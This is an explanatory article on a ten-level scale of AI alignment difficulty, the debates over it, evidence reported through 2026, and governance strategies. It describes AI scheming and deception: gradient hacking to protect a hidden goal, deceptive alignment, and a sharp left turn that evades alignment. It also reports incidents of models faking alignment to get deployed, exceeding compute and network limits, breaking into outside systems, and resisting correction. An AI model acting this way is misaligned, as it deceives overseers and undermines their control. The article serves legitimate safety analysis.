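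Level 7 adds gradient hacking, in which the AI interferes with its own training. The article's example is a chess program with the hidden goal of keeping as many pawns on the board as possible. Whenever training pushes it towards sacrificing pawns, it plays a few bad moves elsewhere, and training corrects those instead. Penalising warning signs could then teach the system to suppress them. Researchers at level 7 would therefore study a contained system's misbehaviour without trying to train it away. The article rates deceptive alignment as less likely than the training game, and gradient hacking as the least likely of the three.

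### The sharp left turn

From level 8 onwards, Martin assumes a sharp left turn, a hypothesis from Nate Soares of MIRI. Under this hypothesis, once AI systems become capable enough, they suddenly understand their situation much better and can consider a far wider range of plans, so they can soon evade any attempt to align them.

Experiments on weaker systems then no longer reliably show what will work on stronger ones. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of a company that has spent years preventing deception and gradient hacking in systems up to human level. It applies the same methods to its most advanced system and deploys it. But the system has found a subtler way to protect a hidden goal, and it starts to pursue that goal once it can act outside the test environment. The methods that worked on earlier systems failed on this one, and the company may not get a second attempt.

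Martin distinguished this from progress that is just very fast. If AI systems do a steadily growing share of AI research, progress might look like a sharp left turn to everyone outside the laboratories. But he argued in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* that the step-by-step oversight he had discussed in 2020 would still be possible inside them. Very fast progress could cause serious problems for governments without raising the difficulty of alignment above level 7.

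*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* doubts that superintelligence needs wholly different methods. People would lose a contest with a hostile AI far smarter than themselves, so they have to stop it from becoming hostile in the first place. That is harder, and the stakes are higher. But the usual argument for new methods assumes that any method for shaping an AI's motives must be too complicated for the AI to understand, and the paper sees no reason to believe this. This weakens one argument for levels 8 to 10. A system's goals could still change in some unforeseen way as its abilities grow, even if it isn't trying to outwit anyone.

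### What the scale measures

The scale is ordinal, so level 8 is harder than level 4 but not necessarily twice as hard. Martin suspected large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. He ordered the techniques by which problems they solve, and each is supposed to solve everything the previous one does and more. The order doesn't reflect how hard the techniques are to develop, so interpretability might turn out to be easier to develop than scalable oversight even though it comes later on the scale.

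By the strictest standard, an alignment technique is sufficient only if it works on AI of any intelligence. Martin also accepted a weaker standard, under which the technique only has to align an AI powerful enough to reduce the overall risk from unaligned AI. The researcher Jan Leike and colleagues, for example, knew of no technique that would work indefinitely, but thought they needed only one good enough to align an AI that could take over alignment research.

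The levels measure technical difficulty, not the chance of survival. People could fail at level 2 because competition pushes companies to train AI on crude targets. The later post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even if alignment is that easy, humanity would probably go extinct unless governments and developers take the danger more seriously.

### The 2024 revision and the missing axis

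*How difficult is AI Alignment?* breaks difficulty down into the tasks an aligned AI has to perform, the feedback it needs to perform them as intended, and its architecture.

The article calls the tasks "high impact tasks", each of which would substantially reduce the risk from AI. They range from making computer systems secure against any attacker to building self-replicating nanotechnology. Earlier writers had often imagined a single "pivotal act" that would end the danger, but Martin expected many AI systems to reduce it gradually. A commenter on the 2023 post, Lorec, compared this to listing the many ways a chimpanzee might beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Martin replied that people would have aligned AI on their side, like a chimpanzee with a chess computer.

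Feedback becomes more complex further up the scale, from human ratings to realistic simulations of deployment, judgements by superhuman AI overseers and information about a system's internal workings. Martin pictured a curve relating the complexity of feedback to the capability of the AI. If the curve is flat, slightly more complex feedback is enough to align a much more capable system, and if it is steep, each gain in capability needs disproportionately more complex feedback. The article has the axes the wrong way round for this, with feedback horizontal and capability vertical. A flat curve would then describe the hard case, in which much more complex feedback allows only a small gain in capability.

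The same feedback may work on one AI architecture and fail on another. Constitutional AI might be enough for an ordinary language model but not for an equally capable system that learned by pursuing a single goal. The article suggests that agents made of several connected language models could be easier to align than one large system, because their decisions are easier to follow.

Including tasks in the definition can change the difficulty level. Suppose that scalable oversight, at level 4, is enough to align an AI that automates interpretability research. Its research makes level 6 techniques available, which people then use to align the AI that secures the world's computers. Martin counts this as a level 4 world, because only the first AI had to be aligned without the help of that research.

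But the first AI's research also has to be right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even without sabotage by the AI, because much of the work is hard to supervise. If so, aligning the first AI may not be enough to reach level 6.

Stephen McAleese, who also writes on LessWrong, thought the scale needed a second axis. His chart in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023) plots the difficulty of aligning an AI against its capability, so the slope shows how quickly alignment gets harder as AI improves. Martin at first agreed that a two-dimensional chart would be better.

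In 2024 he decided against it because people's views on the two questions tend to go together. Those who think AI needs very complex feedback also worry more about other people's misaligned AI, so they expect that only something drastic, such as nanotechnology, will make the world safe. Those who think simpler feedback will work tend to expect that tasks like automating cybersecurity are enough.

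That explains why opinions cluster, but it isn't a good reason to put two quantities on one scale. A commenter on *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggested that the difficulty of the necessary tasks depends more on whether technology favours attack or defence. Martin agreed that this might be the most important factor and added others, such as geopolitics and how quickly dangerous technology spreads. One quantity can therefore be high while the other is low. For example, if AI is easy to align but engineered pandemics are cheap to produce, people may need a very powerful AI that simple feedback is enough to align. Unlike a single level, McAleese's chart can represent that case.

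### Disputes over the ordering

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that Martin had the first few levels backwards. Human feedback rewards whatever looks good to people, so it selects for deceptive behavior even in systems without any intent to deceive. For example, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Simply giving a model instructions doesn't create this pressure. Wentworth therefore expected Constitutional AI to work only in the easiest worlds, RLHF in slightly harder ones and plain instructions in harder ones still.

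Martin agreed that RLHF is worse than plain instructions if deception arises by default. But he thought the same problem occurs at every level of the scale, because any technique that isn't quite good enough may teach a system to hide its faults. He argued that in easy worlds, careful feedback gets rid of cases like the robot hand, and a model trained without that feedback would behave worse. He also didn't count the robot hand as deception, since the system had no intention to mislead.

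The levels can form a single line only if each technique solves every problem that the earlier ones solve. This would be false if, in some worlds, a model is safe with instructions alone but becomes unsafe after training on human ratings (RLHF). In his reply, Martin gives reasons to think that RLHF helps in easy worlds, but he doesn't show that there are no worlds where it makes a safe model unsafe.

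Martin himself gave a similar counterexample at the other end of the scale. Nicholas Kross, another commenter, expected techniques good enough to survive a sharp left turn to work on weaker systems too. Martin thought they might not, because a method for giving a superintelligence the whole of human values could be useless for overseeing a system too limited to represent those values. In that case, a solution at level 8 or 9 would not help at level 4.

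Wentworth would also have moved experiments on dangerous systems from level 7 to level 4. He argued that if researchers can safely test an AI in isolation, and the tests reveal how it will really behave, they don't need elaborate oversight. Martin replied that he meant studying misaligned systems until researchers understood the causes well enough to predict the behavior of much more powerful ones, not testing a system and deploying it if it passed.

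### Worlds defined by their cures

Joseph Bloom liked the scale for introducing people to the field but doubted it would help researchers think clearly. The scale describes the world by listing the solutions that would work in it, though nobody has yet observed the relevant systems. Bloom compared this to ranking illnesses by how hard they are to cure. Cuts heal by themselves, infections need the right drug, and cancers vary enormously, but a biologist who doesn't understand the diseases would learn little from guessing where each one ranks.

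Martin largely accepted this. He had written the post mainly for people in governance and strategy, and he thought Bloom's ranking of illnesses would make a useful poster in a military triage tent. He also thought the scale might correspond to something real, such as how strongly AI systems work against their overseers. The 2024 article partly ties the scale to such a property at levels 4 to 7, where the training game, deceptive alignment and gradient hacking describe what an AI does rather than what would fix it. But it doesn't answer Bloom's point about cancer, because a single AI might have several faults that need techniques from different levels.

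Mateusz Bagiński described a failure in which alignment techniques seem to work well past human level until, in 2100 or so, it gradually becomes clear that AI systems are not doing what people want in situations that people had not tested. By then the systems resist correction, or the economy depends on them too much to turn back. Bagiński would put this failure, which involves neither deception nor a sharp left turn, at level 8 or above.

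Martin put this scenario at level 2. Its AI systems have learned a reasonable approximation of what people want, and that approximation fails late and slowly. People would have decades of help from superhuman AI that more or less did as it was told, and could use that help to foresee the problem. At level 8, alignment techniques break down quickly and unpredictably at around human level.

Which of them is right depends on the standard for "enough". If a technique has to work on AI of any intelligence, then nothing in Bagiński's world was enough, and level 2 is far too low. If it only has to align an AI that can reduce the overall risk, then the technique was enough and people wasted the opportunity. Martin's answer fits the weaker standard, but it means that a world can score 2 out of 10 for difficulty and still end in disaster.

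### Reception and use

In LessWrong's annual review, users look back at posts from an earlier year. McAleese reviewed the scale there and preferred it to the common habit of giving a single probability of doom. Someone who gives a single number has to think up the possible scenarios alone, and readers can't tell from the number what those scenarios were. The scale's ten descriptions make it easier to consider a range of scenarios and give each a probability.

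Users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them for review, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Martin's post came 68th in a vote by 408 people, outside the 50 that the site selected as its best of the year.

Some readers used the levels to say where they or their work stood. Roger Dearnaley wrote that his proposal for detecting deceit as a model learns it should work up to and including level 7, under certain assumptions, and Kross said he was "on" level 8. Olah's looser labels are also still used. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, while *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* placed it somewhere between the steam engine and Apollo.

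*How difficult is AI Alignment?* sketches how different camps might spread their probability over the ten levels. Many AI companies put most of it on the easy levels, with a little on the very hard ones. Organisations that test AI for dangerous abilities, along with some companies, spread it more evenly and give more to the harder levels. Many advocates of a pause in AI development put most of it near the hard end, and some alignment researchers have one peak among the easy levels and another among the hard ones. The curves are illustrations, not survey results, but they show differences that a single probability of doom leaves out. A researcher with two peaks and one who expects medium difficulty could give the same probability of doom and still disagree about which techniques are worth developing.

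## Evidence on the level of difficulty and what it means for AI companies and governments

People can use the ten difficulty levels to make decisions only if they can tell which one matches reality. In *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, Martin listed the kinds of failure to watch for.

At levels 1 to 3, failures are crude. A system learns a goal that is almost right, or exploits an oversimplified objective, without working out what its overseers can't see. Martin's example was an AI that did research by itself. Its objective rewarded completing the research and didn't penalize using resources, so it tried to get around limits on its computing power and downloaded software without permission. It did this even though people were likely to notice, and they did. Quick patches usually fix such faults, much like ordinary software bugs.

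The signs of greater alignment difficulty are the training game from level 4 onwards, deceptive alignment at level 6 and gradient hacking at level 7. Tests in unfamiliar situations can expose the training game but may miss the other two.

A sharp left turn is the sign that alignment difficulty is at levels 8 to 10. It may come too late to serve as a warning, because the first system to undergo one may also be the first that nobody can contain. Until then, a level 8 world could look just like a level 7 world in which the alignment techniques are working.

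In September 2024, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a failure at level 4 or above outside constructed tests. In the closest case, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to put one goal above everything else. In a scenario about urban development, the model chose the answer that would get it deployed and wrote in its reasoning that it could pursue its real goal afterwards. Planning beyond the test is typical of level 6, but Martin thought level 4 oversight could have caught it. He gave the result limited weight because the testers had set out to produce misalignment and had left out many of the simpler safeguards.

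### The evidence of 2026

Where more recent failures belong on the scale is an inference from these criteria, not Martin's own judgement.

Some incidents look like levels 1 to 3. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. The company disclosed a fourth case in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed that case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings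 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Open recklessness fits the lower levels of difficulty, and the cases resemble Martin's research AI. But the lack of concealment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that hides misbehaviour only when it expects a penalty has no reason to hide an attack its testers asked for. The models would have had something to hide only if they believed the systems were real. The incidents therefore don't contradict Martin's 2024 statement or do much to confirm it.

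OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second case, in which staff using a model built for long tasks ran into failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This is the debugging that Martin expected to work at levels 1 to 3. Less reassuringly, the case also shows that a model can pass all its tests and still misbehave in use.

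The failures people find are also a biased sample, because systems that are better at hiding leave less evidence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment would be about as hard as developing the steam engine if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect. He sees little evidence so far to rule out something harder.

Levels 2 and 3 also depend on whether good behaviour carries over from training to new situations, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits.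 If most training carried over that poorly, human feedback would have to cover far more situations than a level 2 world requires.

### When a technique that falls short does harm

Martin argued in 2023 that an alignment technique too weak for transformative AI can be worse than useless. It makes systems look aligned in the short term, and often makes them more useful, which brings in money and speeds up development. It also occupies people who could have worked on something stronger. The training on test-like cases in *Teaching Claude Why* is a small example, since anyone who looked only at the test would have overestimated how much the problem had shrunk.

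This explains a common disagreement among alignment researchers. As Martin put it, everyone more optimistic than you seems to be "just working on capabilities". For example, someone who thinks RLHF is enough to align AI sees work on it as safety research, while someone who thinks alignment needs interpretability sees the same work as making AI more capable and hiding its faults.

Given this uncertainty, Olah proposed that researchers work slightly beyond the current margin of safety research. They should choose methods that would help in some possible worlds and that nobody would otherwise develop, then move on to harder ones. In 2023 Martin mostly accepted this. He thought, for example, that uncertainty about the level of difficulty weakened the case against work on Constitutional AI, because it would help in some worlds even if it did harm in others. But he asked readers whether Olah was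 right, and wondered whether anyone could model the best division of effort.

By 2024 he thought the advice might not always be best. Whether it is depends on how people spread their probability over the levels of difficulty, and each of his four example probability curves leads to different research priorities.

| Curve | Where most of the probability lies | What it implies for research |
|---|---|---|
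| Green | Easy levels, with some chance of extreme difficulty | Follow Olah: deal with the likeliest problems first, then harder ones |
| Yellow | Spread out, with more on the medium levels | Keep advancing step by step, but put more into medium levels and less into techniques like RLHF that already get plenty of investment |
| Red | Very hard or impossible | Skip medium techniques unless they prepare the way for harder ones; improving RLHF may do net harm |
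| Purple | One peak among the easy levels, another among the hard ones | Near-term work is neutral or good, but theory for very hard alignment deserves resources too |

For someone with the red curve, the next technique along is probably not enough. Companies will perfect it anyway, because they need AI that customers can use, so extra work on it mainly helps hide failures. Martin made exceptions for techniques that companies wouldn't develop by themselves and for those that researchers need to master before working on harder ones.

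Olah's advice already included the first exception, so he and Martin disagree less than it might seem. Martin added that a technique can help in some worlds and be neglected, as Olah's conditions require, and still do more harm than good if those worlds are unlikely enough.

A drawback of skipping ahead is that, in Martin's view, the effort needed to make progress and to check whether a technique works rises steeply with the level. At the highest levels, researchers can't provoke the failures they are trying to prevent, so they have to rely on simplified models that may be unrepresentative. One reader replied that AI could do much of the extra work, as it already does when it replaces human raters in Constitutional AI. Martin agreed that his curve of effort against difficulty left this out and was therefore unrealistic. How much human effort automation saves depends on whether people can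 trust the results.

Better evidence about the level of difficulty would therefore be valuable in itself. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that 10–20% of the work is done, and argues that clear evidence of a problem the size of the Apollo program would be a strong reason for much more funding.

### What companies should do if alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, Martin would move resources to work on misuse, economic disruption and international conflict. He assumed that the risk of people misusing aligned transformative AI doesn't depend on how hard the AI was to align. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Misuse is then a fifth of the total risk if misalignment adds 20%, but five sixths if misalignment adds only 1%. The absolute risk of misuse might even be higher if alignment is easy, because people with bad intentions would also find it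 easier to get AI to do what they want.

One of Martin's own proposals for such risks was *AI constitutions are a tool to reduce societal scale risk*, from July 2024. A constitution, or model specification, is a document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. Anthropic's AI used its constitution to criticise its own answers in training, while OpenAI used its specification as a guide for the people who produced training data. Martin expected AI systems to advise on politics, business and war, and he worried about three kinds of failure that could occur even if nobody misused them in an obvious way:

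- AI advisers that bargain too rigidly could push their users into conflicts that neither side wanted.
- AI that is good at persuasion could lead a population towards a fanatical ideology or authoritarian rule.
- Advisers that don't explain their reasoning could gradually make the important decisions while people remain nominally in charge.

He asked companies to add instructions against each. To avoid pointless conflicts, an AI should look for agreements that benefit both sides and focus on each side's needs rather than its opening demands. Neither company's document covered this at the time. On moral and political questions, the AI should separate facts from values, admit what it doesn't know and avoid extreme confidence. When it helps with a decision, it should offer several options and describe their long-term consequences. It should also flag and rewrite manipulative language, even if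 the AI didn't mean to persuade.

The wording would need care. OpenAI's specification already discouraged persuasion, but in practice this often led the model to write something persuasive and then add that users should believe what they want. Martin worried that such disclaimers could make matters worse, because people would think they had made up their own minds.

These changes take little effort, but it is hard to tell whether they would work, because the failures they are meant to prevent may never happen. They would not protect against someone who stole a model and retrained it, and better reasoning might make an AI more persuasive. Martin also set aside the question of whether a model learns what its constitution says. *Teaching Claude Why* is somewhat encouraging on this point, since training on documents about Claude's constitution also improved its behaviour in very different situations.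 Martin suggested testing the new instructions in simulated crises, such as those in earlier experiments where AI agents managed a nuclear conflict.

Putting misuse first assumes that developers will succeed at alignment if it is easy. The forum post that compared easy alignment to building a steam engine disputes this. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. A developer might likewise align one model, scale it up and find that the methods no longer work. The fault might be easy to fix, but a superintelligent system could escape before anyone fixed it. A company that knows how to align its AI might also skip the work for fear of being beaten by a competitor. The post's author put the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10% even if alignment is easy and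 the methods carry over to superintelligence.

On Martin's scale, the first story isn't set in an easy world. A world where earlier methods suddenly fail and nobody can safely experiment on the new system is at level 8, even if the repair would have been simple. The second story is harder for him to dismiss. He would call it a failure of deployment, which his scale doesn't measure, but it could still kill people in an easy world. A company that believes alignment is easy therefore has a reason to work on misuse, but not to be less careful about alignment.

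### Three strategies for governments

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compared three strategies to work out what governments should do at different levels of alignment difficulty.

| Strategy | How it works | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Regulation and international agreements keep careful developers ahead, and many aligned systems defend society | No single point of failure | Too weak if attack outpaces defence or one country breaks away |
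| Strategic Advantage | The United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first | Doesn't need rivals to cooperate, and keeps dangerous AI out of circulation | An arms race, and disaster if the one project fails |
| Global Moratorium | International controls on hardware and large training runs keep AI below a set level of capability | Time for alignment research and defences | Hard to enforce, and countries may cheat |

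Supporters of the first include Christiano, Karnofsky, Anthropic and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for a version of the second, and MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI support the third.

The paper's heat map shows which strategy is preferable for each combination of alignment difficulty and time until transformative AI. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker. Difficulty levels 1 to 3 are easy, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 hard. Timelines of less than five years are short, and those of more than twenty are long.

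If alignment is easy and transformative AI arrives in 2027, two or three years after the paper came out, the authors rule out Cooperative Development because the pressure to race is too strong. Aligned AI is within reach, which strengthens the case for Strategic Advantage. But a moratorium also becomes attractive, since society would have had almost no time to prepare for misuse, and someone might still deploy unaligned AI in the rush.

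If alignment is moderately difficult and timelines are short, the authors prefer Strategic Advantage or a moratorium to cooperation. They argue that regulators would struggle to tell an aligned system from one pretending to be aligned, while a single government project could do as much alignment work on its AI as it wanted. At difficulty levels 5 and 6, they also apply this argument for a national project to longer timelines.

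If alignment is very hard and transformative AI is less than ten years away, the authors favor a moratorium. They call development in that case a "suicide race", because it makes no difference who wins if nobody can control the result. If transformative AI is more than twenty years away, they prefer cooperation even if alignment is very hard, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI in the meantime.

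The paper is inconsistent about when to favor Strategic Advantage. Its summary recommends the strategy when alignment is easy and timelines are short. Its abstract and conclusion connect it with moderate difficulty, and according to the explanation of the heat map, the strategy becomes more favorable as alignment gets harder if timelines are somewhat short. These claims can all be true if they compare the strategy with different alternatives. As alignment gets harder, a national project becomes more attractive relative to cooperation, because ordinary regulation is no longer enough, and less attractive relative to a moratorium, because winning the race is worth less. The case for it would then be strongest at moderate difficulty, though the paper doesn't explain this.

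The boundary between easy and moderate difficulty is also inconsistent. The definitions put level 4 among the moderate levels, but the discussion of Cooperative Development counts it as easy. So even if everyone agreed that the difficulty was at level 4, a government couldn't clearly tell from the paper which strategy to choose.

A government's situation also changes as the arrival of transformative AI gets closer. Arrival in mid-2031 was a medium timeline when the paper came out, but a short one by December 2026. A government that chose cooperation in 2024 might therefore have to reconsider even if it had learned nothing new about AI. Partly for this reason, the authors saw cooperation as the default, from which a government can switch to either of the other strategies. An arms race is much harder to stop. Ending a moratorium could also be dangerous if hardware had kept improving, because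 developers could then run new methods on much faster chips.

### Assumptions and objections

The map makes two large assumptions. The first is that all three strategies are feasible in principle, although the authors thought cooperation would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest. The second is that the reader has no initial preference among the strategies, which the authors admitted was unrealistic. Someone who expects a national AI race to cause a war should start with a strong preference against it, then use the map to adjust that preference.

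The first assumption matters most in the 2027 case. Countries need time to agree on a moratorium and build a system to verify it, but the map makes a moratorium most attractive when they have the least time. The authors suggested agreeing in advance on triggers, such as AI that can replace human scientists, but countries would have to negotiate those early too.

One reader objected that nobody knows the level of difficulty, and that misalignment would be so much worse than delay that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favour a moratorium. The authors replied that each cell of the map assumes certainty about difficulty and timing, and agreed that a moratorium would probably do better under uncertainty. But they thought a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose their lead and with it the chance to build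 defences.

Some invented figures illustrate this reply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is very hard, and that cooperation ends in catastrophe 5% of the time if alignment is easy and 90% of the time if it is very hard. The overall risk from cooperation is then 22%. Suppose also that a moratorium that holds has a 10% risk, while one that fails has a 30% risk if alignment is easy and 90% if it is very hard, or 42% overall. Attempting a moratorium is then safer than cooperating only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of holding. A small chance that alignment is very hard can change which strategy is safer, but so can doubts about whether a moratorium would hold.

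Other readers argued about those doubts. One thought a moratorium would require governments to monitor personal computers everywhere, because a ban on large training runs would delay progress by a year or two at most while researchers found more efficient methods. Another compared controlling computing power to controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people use to make methamphetamine. The first reader replied that imperfect control is good enough for drugs but not for something that could kill most of humanity if a little slipped through. The second expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence, costing billions, and one that could run on a few consumer chips. The map has no variable for how quickly powerful AI becomes cheap, though this partly determines whether a moratorium could hold for long.

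The reader who raised uncertainty also questioned whether an American victory in an AI race would be better for the world than a Chinese one, since an aligned AI does what its owners want, which may not be right. Martin thought it would be better, but he said this alone came nowhere near justifying a race. He said a government would also need good evidence that alignment was easy or moderately difficult and that an arms race would happen whatever it did.
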